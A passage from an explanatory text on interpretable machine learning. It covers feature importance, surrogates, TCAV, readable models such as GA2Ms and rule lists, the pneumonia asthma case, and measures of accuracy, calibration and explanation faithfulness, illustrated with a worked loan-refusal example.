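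As originally defined, SAGE uses the conditional calculation, so like conditional Shapley values it can assign importance to features that the model never uses. If the data included the reminder letter, the letter and the missed payment would each get about 51. Debt would get about 60 and overtake the missed payment, even though the model had not changed. The software that Covert and colleagues propose instead uses the interventional calculation, which draws values for the unknown features from the whole population.

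*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against using such scores to decide which features to drop. If a lender dropped both the letter and the missed payment because each ranked below debt, its squared error would rise by 106.25. Dropping debt instead would raise it by only 62.5.

### Statistical tests for global importance

An importance score is an estimate from a sample, so a small difference between two features may be due to chance. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for these scores. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show that errors in the fitted model bias the scores, and that this bias typically does not shrink fast enough as the data grow. Their method estimates the bias and subtracts it. For scores based on the mean absolute value, they also replace the absolute value function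 with a smooth curve near zero, where it has a sharp corner.

Their intervals describe the true relation between the features and the outcome, not one fitted model. A medical researcher may want that, but a regulator examining the loan model wants to know how this model treats applicants, even if it has learned the wrong relation.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals and a test for a form of SAGE that measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions each feature accounts for. Part of the difficulty is that the calculation squares a noisy average. If the true difference is 0 but each estimate is off by +2 or −2, the square is always 4, so the feature seems to matter. Gnasso splits the random draws into two independent halves and multiplies the estimates from each half. In this example, the product is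 +4 or −4 equally often, so it averages 0.

In 100 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The simulation used an easy case, a linear model with independent, normally distributed features. In theory, the usual normal approximation fails when testing whether importance is zero, because importance cannot be negative, but the false-alarm rate in the simulation stayed near the intended 5%. Gnasso notes that two existing packages for conditional Shapley importance, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide intervals with established coverage.

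### Global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates a complex model across the whole population, while LIME's surrogate imitates it only near one input. The analyst runs the complex model on many inputs and trains a linear formula, a short decision tree or a list of rules to reproduce its outputs. Because the surrogate is trained to match the model's scores rather than to predict whether the applicants repaid, a good surrogate also copies the model's mistakes.

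The best linear surrogate for the loan model, with all eight types equally common, is

score ≈ 52.5 + 20 × income − 15 × debt − 20 × missed

To judge the fit, an analyst calculates the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² / Σ (f(x_i) − average f)²

Here f is the model and g is the surrogate. This surrogate is off by 2.5 points for every applicant, so its average squared error is 6.25. The total variance is 262.5, which means the surrogate explains 97.6% of the variance. It also matches all eight decisions.

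The surrogate is excellent by both measures, yet its estimate of the effect of debt is wrong for every applicant. It also gives Ana and an applicant whose only "yes" is high debt the same score, 37.5, although the model scores them 35 and 40. A high R² shows that the surrogate's predictions are close to the model's on average, but its coefficients may not describe what would happen to any particular person. Adding a term for the combination of debt and missed payment would make the surrogate exact, but with hundreds of features, a surrogate containing every such term might be no easier to read than the model.

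*ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines a surrogate with global SHAP. It selects the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear surrogate to the model's output using only those features. The resulting table lists each feature's importance and its coefficient with a confidence interval, along with the surrogate's R² and a measure of how much the coefficients change when the data are resampled.

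The separate columns are useful because an important feature may have no overall direction. If a model gives its highest scores to middle-aged applicants and equally low ones to the youngest and oldest, age can have a large mean absolute SHAP value but a linear coefficient of zero. The table's confidence intervals and p-values can make the results look more certain than they are, because they do not account for the same data having first been used to select the features.

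### Testing for concepts

Rankings and surrogates work best when the features mean something to a person. A ranking of an image classifier's pixels would not, because the pixel in the top left corner shows something different in every photograph. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a concept chosen by a person affects a whole class of predictions. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst

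1. collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures;
2. runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and takes the direction v that points from "random" to "striped";
4. calculates, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

The last step multiplies the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations by v:

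S(x) = ∇h(activations of x) · v

In a layer with two units, a gradient of (3, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give S = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of them, but it doesn't measure by how much.

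Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction v, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and tests whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result that dots mattered for zebras. Among the results that passed, stripes mattered for zebras, red mattered for fire engines, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

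Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks where they could check which concepts the networks used. They trained four networks on photographs with captions written into the image, varying how often the caption was correct, and then measured accuracy on photographs without captions. The networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but sometimes on the picture and sometimes on the caption to recognize cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. When 50 people looked at saliency maps from some of the same networks, they identified the more important concept 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

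TCAV helped diagnose an error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that signs of bleeding typical of moderate disease also influenced its "mild" grade, and the doctor whom the researchers consulted wanted the model to give those signs less weight for that grade.

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks to try, and a concept can pick up other things its examples have in common. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. TCAV also relies on gradients, so it can miss a concept whose effect has saturated. Other methods look for concepts without being given examples, including those that extract dictionaries of features from language models.

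### Combining local explanations

Whether many local explanations can be combined into a global one depends on the kind of explanation. Shapley values can be combined if they explain the same output against the same baseline and the applicants represent the population in question. Ana's −8.75 for debt, measured against the average applicant, cannot be averaged with the −15 from the comparison with her colleague. Even with a common baseline, an average loses the direction of each contribution and its variation between people. A plot of every applicant's value for debt keeps both, and would show two clusters among people with high debt, at −8.75 and −6.25. Colouring the points by payment record would show that the clusters come from an interaction between debt and payment record.

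Averaging LIME's coefficients loses the same information. The coefficient for debt was −17.3 for Ana, and with the same settings it is −12.7 for someone who has not missed a payment. The average over all applicants is −15, which matches the partial dependence figure but is not correct for any individual applicant.

Combining anchors loses less information, because each anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. Ana's anchor is high debt and a missed payment. Two more anchors, low income with high debt and low income with a missed payment, cover all the other refusals, and none of the three covers an approval. Together they amount to refusing anyone with at least two of the three problems, which is the counting rule from the first section in another form. The combined rule leaves out the scores, so it cannot show how close an applicant came to the threshold.

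## Models simple enough to read directly

A lender can train a model that people can read, which avoids the need to approximate an unreadable one. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable. Their formula or rules are the explanation, so it describes the model exactly, but they may predict less accurately than models that don't have to be readable.

### Scores, trees and rule lists

The simplest readable model is a sparse linear score, which adds up points for a few features and ignores the rest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that picks whole-number points between −10 and 10 by minimising

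average prediction loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for a shorter score. One RiskSLIM score, which a judge could work out by hand, predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four items, such as being aged 18 to 24, add a point each, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and a total of 3 means 88.1%.

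A rule list is a decision tree that reads as a single chain of if-then rules. This list reproduces all eight of the loan model's decisions:

1. If the applicant has high debt and a missed payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if they have a high income, approve.
3. Otherwise, if they have neither high debt nor a missed payment, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Older tree-building algorithms add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS, a newer algorithm, searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

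share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of if-then rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The loan list makes no errors and has three if-then rules, so its value is 0.03. Without the third rule, it would wrongly refuse one of the eight types, and its value would rise to 0.125 + 0.02 = 0.145.

### Additive models with pairs

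A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each feature's fixed points with a curve, so that risk can, for example, stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. Adding terms for pairs of features gives a GA2M:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here g is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to log odds, and β₀ is the starting value. A reader can view each f_j as a line graph and each f_jk as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft, builds these terms from many small decision trees. A GA2M algorithm typically fits the single-feature terms first, ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds terms for the highest-ranked pairs.

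On the loan model's eight scores, the first stage would give the best linear surrogate, which is 2.5 points off for every applicant. The second stage would correct this with a single term for debt and missed payment.

The result is the loan formula, with three effects and one interaction. GA2M software usually shifts each term so that it averages zero across the training data, which changes how Ana's score of 35 breaks down:

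| Term | Original formula | Centred terms |
|---|---|---|
| starting value | 50 | 45 |
| income | +20 | +10 |
| debt | −10 | −7.5 |
| missed payment | −15 | −10 |
| both problems together | −10 | −2.5 |
| Ana's score | 35 | 35 |

Both columns are exact. The first compares Ana with an applicant who has a "no" for every feature, and the second compares her with the average applicant. The same formula explains the whole model and any single decision, with no sampling or fitting.

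### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

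*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home patients who had been surviving because they were admitted.

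The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead because they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can repair the model by setting that term to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and no one on the original project had noticed either pattern.

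A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care and the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under current care. It is dangerous only when used to decide what care to give.

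### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

This is a strong objection to surrogates, but other explanations can be incomplete without being false. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) add in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a defect.

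Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them independently, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a CORELS list with three rules:

- Predict arrest for a man aged 18 to 20.
- Predict arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
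- Predict arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

The comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin acknowledges, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize.

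She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For data with meaningful features, she wrote in 2018, there is often no significant difference between complex and simple models. Recent benchmarks show a larger difference. TabArena compares methods on 51 tabular datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report these ratings from October 2026:

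| Model | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | – |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1859 | – |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1184 | 1411 |
| EBM (readable) | 1192 | 1254 |
| Linear model (readable) | 861 | 988 |

"Combined" means the software averages several tuned versions of the model. With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM, a popular model made of many decision trees. This fits the common claim, repeated in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), that EBMs are about as accurate as such models. After tuning, however, LightGBM is expected to beat the EBM in about 71% of comparisons.

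Tabular foundation models are much further ahead in accuracy. These are large networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They take a new table's labelled rows as part of their input and predict the missing labels without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. Other neural networks still do best on very large tables and on predictions for new groups or later periods. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and its prediction for one applicant depends on all the labelled rows it receives, so there is no short formula to read.

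Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, which makes small differences look large. Cheng and colleagues also report how much of a method's error would disappear, on average, by switching to the best method for each dataset. The figure is 20.6% for the tuned and combined EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 33.8% for the linear model. For Kumo-Tabular, it is 5.7% on classification and 0.7% on regression, where the output is a number. The EBM is therefore modestly behind boosted trees and much further behind the best foundation models.

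Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree was 0.015 behind the best black box on one dataset and 0.19 behind on another. Pair terms can close much of a gap. In *BAM* (Koike, 2026), they reduced an EBM's typical error in a test on bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4.

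Readable models are harder to build for images and text because raw features, such as pixels, mean little individually. Crook and colleagues argue that decades of hand-designed features failed to produce adequate results in these fields, and that neural networks succeeded by learning patterns that people struggle to express. Rudin's counterexample is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. She says such networks are about as accurate as the originals, but gives no figures. They are only partly readable because they learn what counts as similar.

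Many tasks therefore involve a trade-off, but its size depends on the data. Opaque models are also not always better. For example, a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000, well below the EBM's. Rudin's weaker proposal fits this evidence well, because it would require organisations to measure the gap before accepting it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. When data is limited, there are usually many models that come close to the highest accuracy. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

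Crook and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the set is generally large or that a large set must contain a readable model. Even if one exists, finding it may take too long, since searching for an optimal decision tree is computationally hard. They propose treating development time as a third factor alongside performance and explainability. A fair comparison would give analysts as much time to investigate a black box as to design a readable model.

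Having many good models to choose from also limits what an explanation can justify. If exactly half of the applicants like Ana repay their loans, a model that approves all of them is as accurate as one that refuses them all. The lender can explain Ana's refusal accurately by citing the formula, but the analyst could have chosen the equally accurate model that approves her. Readability doesn't remove this arbitrariness, but it lets experts compare the candidates and choose one whose reasons they can defend.

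### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some philosophers reject the demand for explanations altogether, and Buijsman (2026) presents and replies to their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London argues that medicine has often relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that choosing a less accurate but explainable system means missing diagnoses. Maya Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without understanding the model. On this view, patients are better off with the most accurate system even if it is opaque.

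Buijsman replies that accuracy describes only the system, while the outcome usually also depends on the person using it. In one study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate assistant made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it, and developers need those reasons to correct recurring mistakes. Ana cannot learn from performance figures whether the reasoning in her case was sound.

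Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. Current post hoc explanations have also done little to improve people's decisions in most experiments. The pneumonia case raises a more basic problem for London's argument, which needs evidence that a system is accurate in the role it will play. The historical records could only be used to test how well the model predicted deaths under existing care. A trial could have provided the missing evidence, but it would have risked harming patients with asthma, a danger that researchers could find without a trial by inspecting the readable model.

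### Limits of readability

Even a model of a readable type, such as a GA2M or a decision tree, can be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. Each list is exact for the terms it includes, but nobody has checked the entire model by reading it.

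Individual terms can be hard to read too. Koike finds EBMs' curves and heat maps so irregular that practitioners cannot meaningfully check them against what they know. Koike's method restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such terms, its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, between the two EBM results.

Readers also need to know what the features mean. If the loan formula included "risk index from another company", readers could see its weight but not the reasons behind the index. Even a familiar feature can mislead. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 because staff entered 0 when the rate was normal or unmeasured. The model's curve between 40 and 120 beats per minute was based on no patients.

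Correlated features make the weights ambiguous. If the loan model also used the reminder letter that follows every missed payment, weights of −15 for the missed payment and 0 for the letter would give every applicant the same score as −25 and +10. Someone reading the second version might conclude that a reminder helps an applicant. Editing is also risky, because deleting the letter's term from the second version would lower the score of everyone with a missed payment by 10 points. In the pneumonia model, setting the asthma term to zero would not fully remove the dangerous pattern if another feature, such as a record of asthma medication, also encoded it.

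## Testing the accuracy of decisions and explanations

Evaluators can test a model's decisions by comparing them with what later happened, since even reading the model in full does not show whether its decisions are right. An explanation of a model that cannot be read may describe it incorrectly, so evaluators can change the model's inputs and compare what it does with the explanation.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

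Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 100 of them would default. A model refuses 150 applicants, 60 of whom would default.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Approved | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 60 + 810 = 870 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is 87%. Approving everyone would be correct for 900 applicants, an accuracy of 90%, but would identify no defaulters. When defaults are rare, high accuracy mostly reflects how many people repay.

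Two other measures concentrate on the defaulters:

precision = defaulters refused / everyone refused = 60 / 150 = 40%

recall = defaulters refused / all defaulters = 60 / 100 = 60%

Approving everyone would catch no defaults, so its recall is zero. Compared with that policy, the model prevents 60 defaults and turns away 90 people who would have repaid. The lender gains if a default costs it more than one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. The 90 people lose out whether or not the lender gains, and the accuracy figure also doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused.

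Precision and recall depend on the threshold for refusal. A stricter lender catches more defaulters but usually turns away a larger share of good applicants. The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who repays.

A better AUC may change few decisions. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model on 32,581 applications, 21.8% of which ended in default. They left accuracy out of their results because approving everyone would be 78% accurate. Their system combined five models and had an AUC of 0.954, a statistically significant improvement on the best single model. At the threshold they chose, however, it missed only six fewer of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a tuned random forest, and it cut the cost of errors by less than 2%.

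A real lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records would not show that the 90 mistaken refusals in the table were mistakes.

### Calibration and the limits of a model's knowledge

Many models output a risk as well as a decision. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 in every 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 20% default. A common measure sorts people into groups with similar predictions and averages the gaps:

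calibration error = Σ over groups (people in group / all people) × |share who default − average predicted risk|

Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 60% for the 150 people it refuses and 5% for the 850 it approves, but the actual rates are 40% and 4.7%. The average error, weighted by group size, is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.003, or about three percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the refused group, whose risk the model overstates by 20 percentage points.

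Calibration is separate from the ability to rank people. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a risk of 10% could be perfectly calibrated but could not tell them apart. Halving every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. Pratama and Tseng's system ranked applicants well, but its calibration figure, 0.117, missed the standard they had set for it.

Good calibration is an average over people like those in the test data, so it is little evidence that a prediction about someone unusual is accurate. A high predicted probability doesn't show this either. If a model's score keeps rising with income, it will be extremely high for an applicant who earns ten times more than anyone in the training data. Meeting NIST's knowledge-limits principle, which requires a system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended, therefore takes separate checks.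 The software can check that the input is complete and valid, measure how far it lies from the nearest training cases, and flag predicted risks that are too close to the threshold for a reliable decision. When a check fails, the system should withhold its decision, pass the case to a person and report which check failed, so that the person knows whether to ask the applicant for a missing income figure, for example, or to use their own judgement on an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

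These referrals need testing as well. Suppose the model refers 100 of the 1,000 applicants to a loan officer, including 50 of the 130 it would have got wrong. It then makes 80 errors on the remaining 900, and its accuracy rises from 87% to 91%. This figure means little without the number of referrals, because a system could reach almost any accuracy by deciding only the easy cases.

### Three measures of faithfulness

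A decision can, at least in principle, be checked against a right answer, but an explanation usually can't, because nobody knows the true reasons inside an unreadable model. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three of the best-known measures. In all three, s(x) is the model's support for the output being explained.

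infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the features in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the features in R)

Infidelity applies to attributions φ and measures the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change, so lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set of features R given as reasons in an explanation. A low sufficiency score is good because it means that these features alone support the output almost as strongly as the full input does. For comprehensiveness, higher is better, since a high score means that removing the features removes the support for the output.

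Ana's refusal shows how much sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ. In this example, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and "removing" a feature means replacing Ana's value with her colleague's, who has a high income and neither problem.

| Reasons given | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high debt | 55, approve | 1 (best) | 60, approve | 1 (worst) |
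| missed payment | 60, approve | 1 (best) | 55, approve | 1 (worst) |
| both | 70, approve | 1 (best) | 35, refuse | 0 (best) |

Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of two problems, one of which is her debt, and would have accepted her if she had only one of them. An explanation that names only her debt gets the best possible comprehensiveness score, because removing the debt reverses the refusal, and the worst possible sufficiency score, because the debt alone would not have caused it.

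The result also depends on the reference used to fill in the missing values. If the reference is an applicant with a "no" for every feature, keeping only Ana's debt gives a score of 40 and a refusal. The one-reason explanation then passes both tests, because this reference replaces her high income with a "no".

Infidelity has a similar weakness. When Ana is compared with her colleague, her Shapley values attribute a loss of 15 points to debt and 20 to the missed payment. Another explanation could give the effect of removing each problem alone, which is 20 points for debt and 25 for the missed payment.

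| Change to Ana's record | Actual rise in score | Rise predicted by Shapley values | Rise predicted by single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| no high debt | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| no missed payment | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| neither problem | 35 | 35 | 45 |

If the test makes only the first two changes, the infidelity is 25 for the Shapley values and 0 for the single effects. If it makes all three equally often, the figures are 16.7 and 33.3, so the Shapley values score better.

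### Deletion tests and retraining

A deletion test checks a whole ranking of features by removing them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output changes early. With the colleague as reference, removing Ana's missed payment, debt and income in that order takes her score from 35 to 60, 70 and 70, an average rise of 31.7 points. Removing income first gives 35, 60 and 70, an average rise of 20. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input and restores features to it.

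Removing pixels from a photograph leaves something that looks like no photograph the network has ever processed. If the score collapses, the reason may be the loss of important evidence or simply the strangeness of the picture. Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, is meant to separate the two:

1. Rank the features of every training and test input with the explanation method.
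2. Overwrite the top-ranked share, such as 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls, and compare this with the fall after overwriting features at random.

After retraining, the altered inputs resemble the model's training data, so a fall in accuracy shows that the removed features carried information. But the test then measures the new model rather than the one being explained. A retrained loan model could use the reminder letter in place of the missed payment and lose no accuracy, which would make an explanation that correctly ranked the missed payment first look worthless. The test also requires the ability to retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often use post hoc explanations where they have no access to the model.

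Feature attributions can also be uninformative when a model is very confident. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records. One boosted-tree model had an AUC of 0.992, yet TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero for some cases it predicted with near certainty. Overwriting the model's top three features changed its predictions by about 38% on average, as did overwriting 82 of its 83 features. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model that relied on only three features would behave the same way. Their "Trust Score" is unsafe to use because its fidelity component is highest when removing the features changes nothing, the opposite of its intended meaning.

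### A proof that faithfulness measures can conflict

Ana's case showed that one explanation can pass one test and fail another. Shanklin and colleagues prove something stronger, that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example with four yes/no features. The input to explain has all four, the reference has none, and the model's scores include the following:

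| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |

Removing each of the four features on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The example compares three explanations, and the two highest-ranked features in each are its stated reasons. Infidelity is calculated here from these single-feature removals only.

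| Explanation | Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation performs better on one measure. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the model's score is only 1 when it has just features 1 and 2. An auditor's choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation performs better. The model isn't especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. This constructed example shows that no general argument rules out such conflicts, but it doesn't show how often they arise in practice.

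Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices behind every such measure. The first is which changed inputs to compare with the original, the second is what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and the third is how to combine the comparisons into one number. They write this as

faithfulness = combine over comparisons ω of [assessment of the model's response to ω]

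and reconstruct eight existing measures in this form. PGI and PGU, the "prediction gap" measures in the table, come from OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark of explanation methods.

| Measure | Changed inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | output moves as the attributions predict | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | output moves more when the group's attributions are larger | correlation |
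| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | output falls | one comparison |
| Deletion curve | top features removed step by step | output falls early | average |
| PGI | top features disturbed | output moves in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion curve | top features restored step by step | output recovers early | average |
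| PGU | other features disturbed | output stays the same | average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the problem lies in an incomplete idea of faithfulness, not in disagreement among researchers or inaccurate measures. A faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but a list of features doesn't settle what that claim is. For example, "high debt" as an explanation of Ana's refusal could mean that she would have been approved without it, which is true, or that it alone was enough for a refusal, which is false. The right measure depends on which claim the explanation makes in its setting. This argument applies only to measures that compare a fixed model's outputs. It doesn't cover ROAR, which changes the model, or any standard that requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps.

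### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

The case study is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 for explaining refusals in the notices that lenders must send to rejected applicants. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their log odds of default among the factors, then lists the factors with the largest shares.

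Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection is equivalent to maximising a faithfulness measure. For a notice N that names k factors, the measure is

correlation over groups D of [s(x) − s(x with D replaced), share of N's factors that are in D]

The procedure weights the groups as KernelSHAP does. A notice scores well if replacing more of its factors with the reference values tends to lower the predicted risk further. Two choices in this procedure need justification.

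One choice is the reference, the applicant or group with whom the refused applicant is compared. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and it is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. Official guidance offers a comparison with people who barely passed. These points favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows one, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. For Ana, changing the reference from the average applicant to people who barely passed ranks her debt above her missed payment.

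The other is how to treat joint effects, and the right treatment is not clear from the setting. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

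Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would give the right answer in this case but not in others. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, removing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give no weight to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open, and they leave the other two parts of the measure, the favourable response and the method of combination, for future work. A lender could avoid the problem in their example by naming all four factors, which American guidance permits, but this would not work for a model with dozens.

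### How often explanation methods disagree

The eight reconstructed measures are a small sample. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups, whereas earlier reviews had reported between 10 and 90 individual measures. Faithfulness is one of seven qualities in its scheme, alongside brevity, plausibility to people, coverage, stability under small changes, consistency and computational efficiency. The review found no agreed standard for evaluation, and many studies still rely on showing a few explanations that look right.

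An explanation that looks right is weak evidence that it is accurate. If a heatmap for a picture of a bird highlights the sky, the network may have learned to use the sky, or the network may be sound and the heatmap wrong. A person can't tell which by looking at the picture. A heatmap that highlights the bird is no more reliable, since a faulty method could produce it for a network that relies on the sky.

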